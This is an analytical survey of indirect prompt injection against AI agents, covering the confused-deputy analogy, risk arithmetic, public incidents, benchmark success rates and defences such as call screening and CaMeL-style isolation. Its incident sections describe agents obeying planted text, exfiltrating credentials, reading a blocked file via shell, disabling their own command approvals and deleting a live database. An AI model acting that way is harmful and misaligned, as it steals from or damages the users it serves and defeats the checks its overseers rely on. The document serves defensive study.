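Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where someone tries to trick a model into saying something its developer has forbidden. Jailbreaking may embarrass the developer, but attackers can use prompt injection to steal from the user.

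Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token, whatever the source of the earlier ones. He thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to limit its likelihood and impact.

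### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead leave text on a web page or in an email for somebody else's assistant to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection, and it is the kind that matters for agents that work on a user's behalf.

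They tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on mock applications built with OpenAI's models. One of those models used ReAct prompting, while GPT-4 was given only a description of the tools. The mock tools could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes, but they returned only prepared content, so no request reached a real system.

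The effects of the injected text depended on the tools. Bing Chat could search and talk, and Greshake and colleagues got it to coax a user into revealing their real name and to promote a fake prize. The mock email assistant read the address book and sent the injected text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then have read it. An assistant with a memory saved part of the instructions and followed them again in a new session when the user asked about the previous conversation.

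These demonstrations did not measure how often such attacks would work. An attempt to influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions was much less effective inside larger programs. But two observations still matter for agents. Bing Chat stopped the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden instructions, yet followed similar ones from a web page. The attacker often had to state only a goal, because the model worked out the persuasion. An agent that plans well may therefore also pursue an injected goal well, if it accepts one.

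Developers have since trained models to resist injected text, but they have also made the mock tools real.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a protected folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

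The company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which the customer could not have done directly.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two sources and could not keep the two apart. It needed the customer's authority to write the customer's output and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics. Hardy insists that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. The same can happen to an email assistant. If it only summarises messages, a hostile email may produce a bad summary, but once somebody connects it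 to a bank, the same email may cost money.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to agents, which often have files, credentials and connections that the attacker lacks. In the invoice task, the supplier, Harrow Lighting, can ask for money but can't take it from the customer's account. The agent that reads the supplier's text can take it, because it acts with the customer's authority.

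Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries the permission to write to it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one. A payment tool that accepts only an invoice number from the model uses a similar idea.

Programmers can fix a compiler by rewriting it to specify which authority it is using for each file, but they can't fix a language model this way. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because nobody can make it keep its sources apart with the same certainty. The software around the model has to separate them.

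### If the invoice contains text for the agent

Suppose invoice 2208 lists the 40 desk lamps as before, but also contains text addressed to any agent that reads it. Harrow Lighting may not know about the text, because somebody else could have broken into its mailbox and altered the file. The agent's first three steps are the same. At step 4 it opens the invoice, and the text enters the context, where it stays for the rest of the run unless the harness removes it.

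If the model ignores the injected text, the agent pays the right amount and the user may never learn of the attempt. If the model follows it, any later call can change. The agent might pay a different account at step 8 or save the invoice over another file at step 10. It might also run an extra search the user never requested and attach a contract from elsewhere in the mailbox to the reply at step 13. Its final message might still report that the invoice is paid and filed, and its written reasoning might not mention the injected text.

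A harness that compares each payment with the purchase order would refuse an account that doesn't end in 3096, whatever had led the model to choose it. But that check wouldn't examine the reply, and the user's approval of the payment wouldn't cover an attachment to a later email. Each check protects only its own tool, and an attacker can try the others, so every tool an operator adds needs its own check.

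A false invoice can also fool an agent without any injected instructions. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million fraudulent emails that impersonated chief executives and asked their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included an invented invoice and a fabricated conversation about it to make the request more convincing. An agent that believed such an invoice would be making a factual mistake, as an employee might, so even a model that never followed injected instructions would need to check the invoice against an order.

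### The expected loss

The stakes can be written as a product:

expected loss = P(read) × P(obeyed | read) × H(tools)

P(read) is the chance that the agent reads hostile text during a task, and P(obeyed | read) is the chance that it then follows the instructions in that text. H(tools) is the resulting harm, which depends on the agent's tools. For H(tools), David C recommends assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

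Even a small chance of obeying an injected instruction adds up over many exposures. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent obeys 1% of the hostile texts it reads and that each exposure is independent. The chance that it resists all of n texts is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% after 10 texts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. An agent that reads one hostile email a week would reach 100 in just under two years.

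Suppose three assistants use this model and serve people with $20,000 in the bank. The first can only read and answer. The second can pay, but the bank stops it once it has spent $150 in total. The third can pay without a limit. Assume that when the read-only assistant obeys an injected instruction, it produces a fake bank message, and that one user in 200 believes it and loses everything. These figures are illustrative.

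| Assistant | Average harm if it obeys one text | Expected loss per hostile text read |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | $100 | $1 |
| Can pay up to $150 in total | $150 | $1.50 |
| Can pay without a limit | $20,000 | $200 |

After 100 hostile texts, the assistant without a limit has a 63% chance of having emptied the account, for an expected loss of about $12,700. With the $150 limit, the expected loss from payments is about $95. Setting a limit at the bank is much easier than matching it by improving the model alone, because a developer would have to cut the share of hostile texts the model obeys from 1% to 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000.

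The read-only assistant could do more harm than the capped one. If one user in 100 believed the false message instead of one in 200, the average harm would be $200, more than the $150 the capped assistant can pay out. The capped assistant could show the same message, though, and its limit covers only the payments it makes itself. The limit also has to apply to the total, or the assistant could make a long series of $150 payments after obeying a single injected text.

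Independence is the least realistic assumption here. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 users of the same assistant, it may fail with all of them or work with nearly all. Attackers can also try different texts and keep the ones that work, so an agent that obeys 1% of injected instructions in a test may obey more in practice. Willison argues in a post collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that 99% protection is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. That standard is right when one successful attack would be ruinous. If an assistant can lose at most $150, a company might reasonably accept the risk, much as shops accept some theft.

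The three factors also affect each other. Kashyap and colleagues write that the impact of a successful injection grows in proportion to the agent's access. But a browser also increases P(read) because it brings in more text written by strangers, and an agent that controls more money is a more attractive target. Some tools are also much more dangerous together, so the total harm can grow faster than the number of tools.

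### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known example of such a combination. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A stranger could email an instruction to the invoice agent, which could then search the mailbox, find a confidential contract and send it in a reply.

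Taking away any one of these powers blocks the theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that its user or operator wrote, an outsider can't instruct it. If it can't communicate outside, it may still copy the contract into its context, but the attacker never receives it. An email agent is hard to protect because its mailbox contains both private data and text from outsiders, and permission to send gives it the third power.

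Data can leave by routes that are difficult to recognise, including web requests and images or links offered to the user. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in Claude's chat app to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and to links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported a demonstration by Ayush Paul, who had found that permission to follow those links was enough to leak data. The pages that Claude chose to open on Paul's website revealed a user's name, home city and employer, although the tool never sent a message. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

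People also assemble the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to connect servers from different suppliers, and each supplier can vouch only for its own. A user might connect one server that gives access to customer records, another that reads web pages, and a third that posts to a chat channel. Sometimes a single server is enough. A GitHub server could read private code, read issues that strangers can write in public projects, and publish proposed changes. Kashyap and colleagues cite public incidents in which text in GitHub issues led coding agents to copy data out of private repositories.

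The trifecta describes the theft of information, so an agent can pass Willison's test and still be dangerous. An attacker who wants to divert a payment or delete a folder needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do it. An agent with no access to private documents could still pay the wrong person. Restricting outgoing requests, as OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode has done since June 2026, would not prevent an agent from overwriting a file on the user's disk.

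### What happened in the public cases

In most published cases, researchers attacked their own accounts or test systems as demonstrations. A few involve text that criminals sent. The cases below start with an assistant that only displayed a message and end with an agent that ran commands.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), Vissers and Van hamme, of the security company Blue41, describe a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They transferred €0.02 to an account and put text intended for the bank's AI assistant in the payment description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and then showed a phishing message, a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

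The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions, so it would have been much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. Bunq already had filters for hostile text, but this description looked harmless on its own. Nobody lost money, because this was a controlled test, and Blue41 confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the problem. A real attack would have caused a loss only if a customer had believed the message and entered their details. Vissers and Van hamme note that the risk is larger if an assistant can also operate the account.

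On 22 October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security observed a fraud campaign aimed at both people and AI email agents. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its report on the campaign, and Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026) summarises the findings. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They contained invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity firm, and a 10% discount that was about to expire added some pressure.

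The emails also contained instructions for any agent that read the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice to an accounts-payable address at the same company. The agent would not have needed a payment tool. An invoice sent from the financial controller's account looks as if the controller has seen it, so someone in accounts might pay it as routine.

When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the added text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an attack and advised the user to report it. The attack was real, but Trent doesn't mention any agent forwarding the email or any company paying.

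The evidence about agents making payments is weaker. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that the security company Zscaler had documented two active campaigns in which websites tried to steer agents into making payments or trusting fake sites. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which refers to financial losses but names no victim and gives no amount. The entry is reasonable evidence that people have tried this, but it gives little indication of how much money they have taken.

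In November 2025, Willison described a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The agent, which ran on Gemini, read a web page that posed as a guide to connecting business software. It then collected pieces of the user's code and the credentials for an Amazon cloud account, and used its browser to send them to an outside site.

When Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the file that held the credentials, the model read it with a shell command instead. Google had restricted the file tools but not the general-purpose shell. At the time, Google listed this kind of data theft as a known issue it was working to fix. PromptArmor demonstrated the theft but did not report a victim. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database with a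 token it had found by chance, and a thief with a similar token could do the same deliberately.

An exception to an approval rule can let data leak, as a case from May 2026 shows. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Although these messages stayed in the user's inbox, Willison reported a demonstration in which opening one could leak links to the user's stored files, and anyone with those links could download the files.

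**Running commands.** GitHub Copilot's agent mode had a more serious weakness, catalogued in 2025 as CVE-2025-53773. According to Kashyap and colleagues, text in a source file or an issue could lead the agent to change its own settings so that it no longer asked before running commands, and then to run a command the attacker chose. The agent could change this setting because the user had let it edit files in the project, and one of those files controlled the approvals. Kashyap and colleagues do not describe any victims.

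### Why there are few confirmed victims

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) said in May that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all of the injections Sublime was finding in real email were meant to make an AI security filter classify a malicious message as harmless. The messages were otherwise ordinary phishing emails, and their intended victims were still people.

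By autumn, some attackers were also targeting AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both users and their assistants. The invoice campaign that Sublime reported followed later the same month. Both companies sell protection against such emails, and their reports do not establish how common the attacks are, but they do suggest that criminals now expect agents to read some of their emails.

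The number of known victims may be low partly because few agents have had tools that a thief could use to steal much. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, opened only in November 2026, and its users approve every purchase. Criminals can also still make money by sending people ordinary false invoices. But some victims may not know they were attacked. A stolen file is still in its folder, and there may be no sign that a copy was sent out unless the company logs its agent's tool calls and somebody reads the log.

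David C expects a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by his account it peaked only around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them.

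## How often injected instructions work, and what reduces their success

Most of the evidence about how often prompt injection works comes from tests, because there are so few confirmed victims. Researchers give an agent a mailbox or a bank account full of invented data, plant instructions in something it will read, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates run from 0% to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model, so a rate means little without the setting, the number of attempts and the effort the attacker made.

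### A simulated bank and 629 attacks

Many researchers still test agents with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud drive), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent uses tools to read and change the simulated data, so it has to work through several steps, as it would with real accounts. Researchers can insert attacks into gaps left in some of the messages, files and web pages.

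Debenedetti and colleagues created the test cases by pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Cases | Example of a task | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite someone whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
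| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

The tests include 97 tasks, 27 attacker goals and 629 cases. In a banking case, the agent might open a bill to find out what to pay and come across text meant to make it pay the attacker.

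AgentDojo reports usefulness and security separately, with three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.
- The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate alone can't show whether a defence is good, because an agent that never opened an email would be perfectly secure but useless. An agent can also pay both the bill and the attacker in the same run, and a user who checked only the bill would see nothing wrong. Ordinary code scores the agent, mostly by inspecting the simulated accounts after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that had fooled the agent might also fool the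 judge.

The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The main attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, according to the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives a rate of under 25% for the best-performing agents. Success rates varied widely. In the Slack setting, where outsiders had written much of what the agent read, attacks worked 92% of the time. One attacker's goal in the travel setting was never achieved, because it required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details, and the agent usually managed only one of the two.

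More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found this unsurprising because a weak model often accepted the attacker's instruction but failed to carry it out. Some of the low attack success rates from that period therefore reflect the models' incompetence rather than any defence against injected instructions.

### Rates for newer models

AI companies now publish injection results in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives the most detail. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers the previous model, and a later article in The Decoder covers Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures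 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures for its successor.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7 / 33.6 / 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8 / 78.6 |
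| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attempts | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | Not stated | 2.87 |

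Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test listed, but immediately adds a caveat about malicious instructions. Opus 5's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to Anthropic's more recent models on these tests.

OpenAI reports separate scores for direct attacks, in which the person typing tries to override instructions that rank above their own, and indirect attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones, a rate roughly 75 times as high. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones, and only the second score is relevant to choosing an agent to read mail. TechRepublic notes that such percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

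The security company PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services and has an interest in hard tests. But if the claim is right, attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have a 0% success rate on every other known benchmark, and those results reflect the limits of the benchmarks as well as the model's resistance.

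The same caution applies to Opus 5's browser result, in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic or its testers chose them, and an attacker would choose different ones.

Whether an injected instruction succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a screen, attacks succeeded at least once in more than three quarters of the tests. The coding result would have badly misled a company deploying a screen-operating agent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings to examine whether their security ranking changes with the test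 conditions.

### One attempt or a hundred

A rate "after k attempts" is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. If the attempts were independent and each worked with probability p, the rate would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as in the earlier example of an agent that obeys 1% of hostile texts.

If every scenario had Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, this formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because p varies widely between scenarios. Injections succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others, so more attempts add little once the vulnerable scenarios have been compromised.

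Opus 5's 2.0% is a rate after 15 attempts. By the same formula, that would mean about 0.13% per attempt if all scenarios were equally hard. If a few scenarios failed on the first attempt and the rest never did, the single-attempt rate would also be close to 2%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and this fifteenfold range is too wide to compare with OpenAI's 2.87%. The two companies also used different attacks, so their figures wouldn't be comparable even if the number of attempts were the same.

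The relevant success rate depends on how many times the attacker can try. Somebody who sends one fraudulent invoice to one company gets one attempt, so the single-attempt rate applies. A criminal who can subscribe to the same assistant can practise on it as many times as they can afford, and the victim sees none of the failures. The 100-attempt rate is closer to that case, but it may still understate the danger because it comes from a fixed list of attacks, while a criminal can use each failure to improve the next attempt.

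Even the success rate for a single attempt depends heavily on which attack is used. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard attacks from the research literature on the same undefended agent in AgentDojo. Six succeeded between 2.1% and 3.6% of the time, and the seventh succeeded 45.1% of the time. A test using only those six would have given a rate of about 3% and missed the agent's vulnerability to the seventh.

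### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All the attacks in that comparison were fixed, meaning their authors wrote them without the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *AttriGuard*) give this attacker complete knowledge of the agent, the defence and the user's task, and let it see everything the agent reads and writes, including the defence's responses. A program then uses that feedback to improve the attack over many rounds.

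The AttriGuard paper (He and colleagues) tested several defences that had done very well against fixed attacks, and found that attacks succeeded between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time once the attacker could adapt. Against AttriGuard, the paper's own defence, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6.6% in the same kind of test on Gemini 2.5, an older model.

He and colleagues consider such a well-informed attacker unlikely in practice, and they are probably right about the details, since a stranger doesn't normally know what a user will ask next or see what the agent reads. But the defence itself is often public or on sale, so it is unwise to rely on keeping it secret. The adaptive rate is best read as a pessimistic bound and the fixed rate, which is the only one publicly available for most products, as an optimistic one.

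Cutting the success rate of fixed attacks from 45% to 0.65% may be a smaller achievement than cutting that of adaptive attacks from 80% to 7%. A defence that lets 6.6% of adaptive attacks succeed can look worse in a table than one that was never tested against them.

### Training a model to ignore planted text

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can prepare training examples with one slot for the user's instruction and another for data, put instructions in both, and reward the model for following only those in the first. They hope the model will then also ignore instructions in a supplier's invoice. OpenAI has also used self-play to train GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks automatically.

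Training a model against injections is the most convenient defence for the user of an agent, because it comes with the model, requires no changes to the harness and doesn't prevent any kind of task. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models on Gray Swan's test suggests that models are getting better at resisting injections, although the published rates don't separate the effect of this training from other improvements. Wen and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are more susceptible to injection, and AgentDojo's first results showed the same pattern. Recent Claude models don't fit it, since the newer ones are more capable and resist more.

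*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist of one attack repeated with small variations, so its size is a bad measure of how much a model can learn from it.

Some developers try for a similar effect without training by marking the untrusted text and telling the model to follow no instructions inside the marks, or by repeating the user's request after every tool result. In tests by Ying and colleagues, marking cut the strongest attack's success rate from 45.1% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 85% to 62.5%. Repeating the request raised that share to 90%, but the strongest attack still succeeded 17.6% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues had also seen task completion rise two years earlier, and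 thought such methods might keep the model focused on its task. They doubted that repetition would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

All of these methods rely on the model that has read the hostile text to decide whether to follow it. Ying and colleagues found that models often detected an injection when asked directly whether a text contained one, yet acted on it during a task. This gap is the main argument for having something other than that model do the check.

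### Screening text and tool calls

A screen can check the model's input or its output. In input screening, the older idea, a small classifier trained on known attacks checks each email or web page and stops the run if it finds something suspicious.

Ordinary business email is full of instructions, so a filter that is too sensitive to them blocks legitimate work. In AgentDojo's first tests, a widely available classifier raised so many false alarms that it significantly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Ying and colleagues tested a classifier from the same company in 2026. It cut the strongest attack's success rate to 3.6%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 85% to 40%.

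Suppose an office agent reads 10,000 messages a year, ten of them hostile, and a much better filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages. It would stop nine or ten attacks and about 100 harmless messages. Someone would have to review all 110 or so, and more than nine in ten would be harmless.

Screening tool calls avoids some of this, because the question is no longer whether a text looks like an attack but whether an action fits the user's request. In AgentVisor, a second model reviews each call before the harness runs it. This reviewer never receives the raw email or web page. It works from the standing instructions, the user's request and a short structured record of earlier calls, and makes three checks:

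1. Whether this assistant should be using the tool at all.
2. Whether the purpose of the call follows from the user's request.
3. Whether the arguments match the people, accounts and limits that the user named or the task has established.

In the invoice task, a search for contracts would fail the second check, and a payment to an unfamiliar account should fail the third. The reviewer then explains the failure, and the agent gets one chance to write a better call. This matters because a simple refusal would end the task and leave the supplier unpaid.

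AttriGuard makes a similar judgement by experiment. When the agent proposes a call, the software reruns that step with the same history, but rewrites the outside text to weaken anything that works as an instruction while keeping the facts. If the agent again proposes a call with the same meaning, the user's request probably prompted it; if not, the outside text probably did. A payment to Harrow Lighting should pass this test, because the user asked for one. An agent defended this way uses about twice the tokens of an undefended one.

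Screening can also take place at a lower level, in the operating system. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which monitors the requests that an agent's programs make to open files, start other programs or connect to the network, and compares them with what the user asked for. If a request violates the user's instructions, Argus stops only the process responsible and lets the agent replan. Across four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1, Argus stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, and the agents completed 97% to 98% of their tasks. The wide spread between models is a little disappointing, because Argus is meant to work with any of them. Screening at this level suits agents that run commands on a computer. Payments are harder to judge, because the operating system handles only a connection to the bank, which an invoice agent needs for legitimate payments too.

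A screen that relies on a model's judgement can make injected instructions less likely to succeed, but it cannot guarantee that they will fail. AttriGuard, for example, is "not provably robust", according to He and colleagues.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

The fourth approach restricts the agent in advance, so that hostile text can do less harm even if the model follows it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version in 2024. Before GPT-4o read anything untrusted, it had to choose which tools the task required, and the harness withheld the others. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, would be able to read them but not send any. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, the best result of the defences they tried.

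They also explained that the method would not be enough. It fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something, or when the tools for the user's task are sufficient for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. The invoice agent has this second weakness because it needs the payment tool for its work, and an attacker can steal money with that tool alone.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further by controlling the data as well as the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planner model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model has no tools and can only extract values from the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

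For invoice 2208, the planner would write a program along these lines before anyone opened the email:

1. Find Harrow Lighting's latest invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number, the total and the account.
3. Open that purchase order and compare the total and the account.
4. If they agree, pay, file the invoice and reply to the supplier. Otherwise stop and tell the user.

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to search the mailbox for contracts. The quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't pass instructions to the planner, and the program has no step that searches for contracts. Text in the invoice can still change the values in step 2, but it can't add steps to the program.

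An attacker could still change a value, such as an account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, it checks the tool, the arguments and their labels against a policy, then allows or denies the call. If the company's policy required account numbers to come from its own purchase orders, a payment to a number found only in the email would fail. Another policy could keep text from internal files out of messages to outsiders. This approach resembles the capabilities that Hardy proposed for his confused compiler in 1988.

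Wen and colleagues' system, AGENTSYS, tries to keep the isolation without a fixed plan. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result in its own context and returns only values in a format the main agent has specified, such as an amount and a date. Ordinary code checks these values, and the main agent can then use them to decide what to do next. This also keeps injected instructions out of the main agent's context, whereas in an ordinary agent they stay there and the model processes them again at every step. In undefended runs of four rounds, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first round and 5.9% when they arrived in the third. Part of this difference is to be expected, since an instruction that arrives late has fewer steps left to affect.

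The table lists the published results for defences that screen calls or isolate text. The teams used different models and attacks, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Defence | Who measured it | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVisor | Ying and colleagues, its developers | 0.65% | Not tested | 1.45% less utility on average |
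| AttriGuard | He and colleagues, its developers | 0% | 6.6% on Gemini 2.5 | About 3% less utility, twice the tokens |
| AGENTSYS | Wen and colleagues, its developers | 0.78% on AgentDojo, 4.25% on a second benchmark | Tested; developers call it robust | None: 64.4% of tasks completed, 63.5% undefended |
| CaMeL | He and colleagues, developers of a rival | 0% | Its protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks | About 20% less utility, five times the tokens |

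Nearly every row comes from people testing their own defense. The exception is CaMeL, which was tested by researchers with a competing defense, so it may show a larger loss of usefulness than its own developers would find. Still, one would expect some loss from a design that has to plan without seeing the data it will handle. Wen and colleagues also report that isolation without their extra checks held attack success to 2.19%, so most of their protection comes from the system's structure rather than from a model's ability to spot attacks.

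CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Kashyap and colleagues point out that a company can't add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the part that handles tool calls. Someone also has to write the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends CaMeL for companies that can't retrain a model but need verifiable control over what the model does. It also warns that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which weakens strong claims about where data can go. *CaMeLoT* addresses this kind of problem by adding temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it.

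### Approving every action

An employee who had to approve each of an agent's actions, as is often suggested, could receive too many requests to check carefully. AgentDojo's longest tasks require 18 tool calls, so an employee who gave an agent 20 such tasks in a day would receive 360 requests. At ten seconds each, they would take an hour, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read an email, let alone compare an account number with a purchase order.

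Attacks are harder to catch when they are rare. If one hostile call turned up in a month of 22 working days, the employee would have to find it among 7,920 requests. The experiment with Claude Code's testers showed that people do not read that carefully, since only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command. If an agent followed 2.87% of the injections it read and its user caught 13.6% of the resulting calls, about 2.5% of the injections would still succeed. A reviewer who caught nine out of ten calls would reduce that to 0.3%, but only if requests were rare enough for someone to stay that attentive.

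A reviewer has more chances to catch an attack that takes several steps. The attackers' goals in AgentDojo take from one to twenty steps, and a person who missed the first odd call might notice the fourth. But the most valuable goals can take few steps. Diverting a payment takes one call, and the request looks the same as a legitimate one except for the account number.

Requiring approval makes much more sense for a few actions than for all of them. With 100 invoices a day, asking the user about only the payment and the reply cuts the number of requests from 500 to 200, which is still a lot. If ordinary code first compared each account and total with the purchase order, a person would need to look at only the mismatches, perhaps three or four a day. The person could also investigate those, for instance by telephoning the supplier.

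Restricted designs don't eliminate user approvals either. According to Kashyap and colleagues, CaMeL needs the user's confirmation to proceed after a policy blocks an action, whereas some other defences let the agent replan by itself. With strict policies and untidy data, the user could again face a stream of approval requests, and the agent would also be a fifth less useful.

### Whether anyone can solve it

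OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view. Both are referring to models that read instructions and data in one sequence of text. Debenedetti and colleagues thought in 2024 that stopping stronger, adaptive attacks would probably take a breakthrough in models' ability to tell instructions from data. However, The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers, and the researchers behind CaMeL and similar designs hold that software can make some attacks impossible whatever the model does.

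The two camps disagree less than it seems. Even if a trained model resists 98% of attacks, or all of 129, there is no guarantee that it will resist the next one, and nobody has shown how training could provide one. The restricted designs do provide guarantees, but each covers only part of the prompt injection problem.

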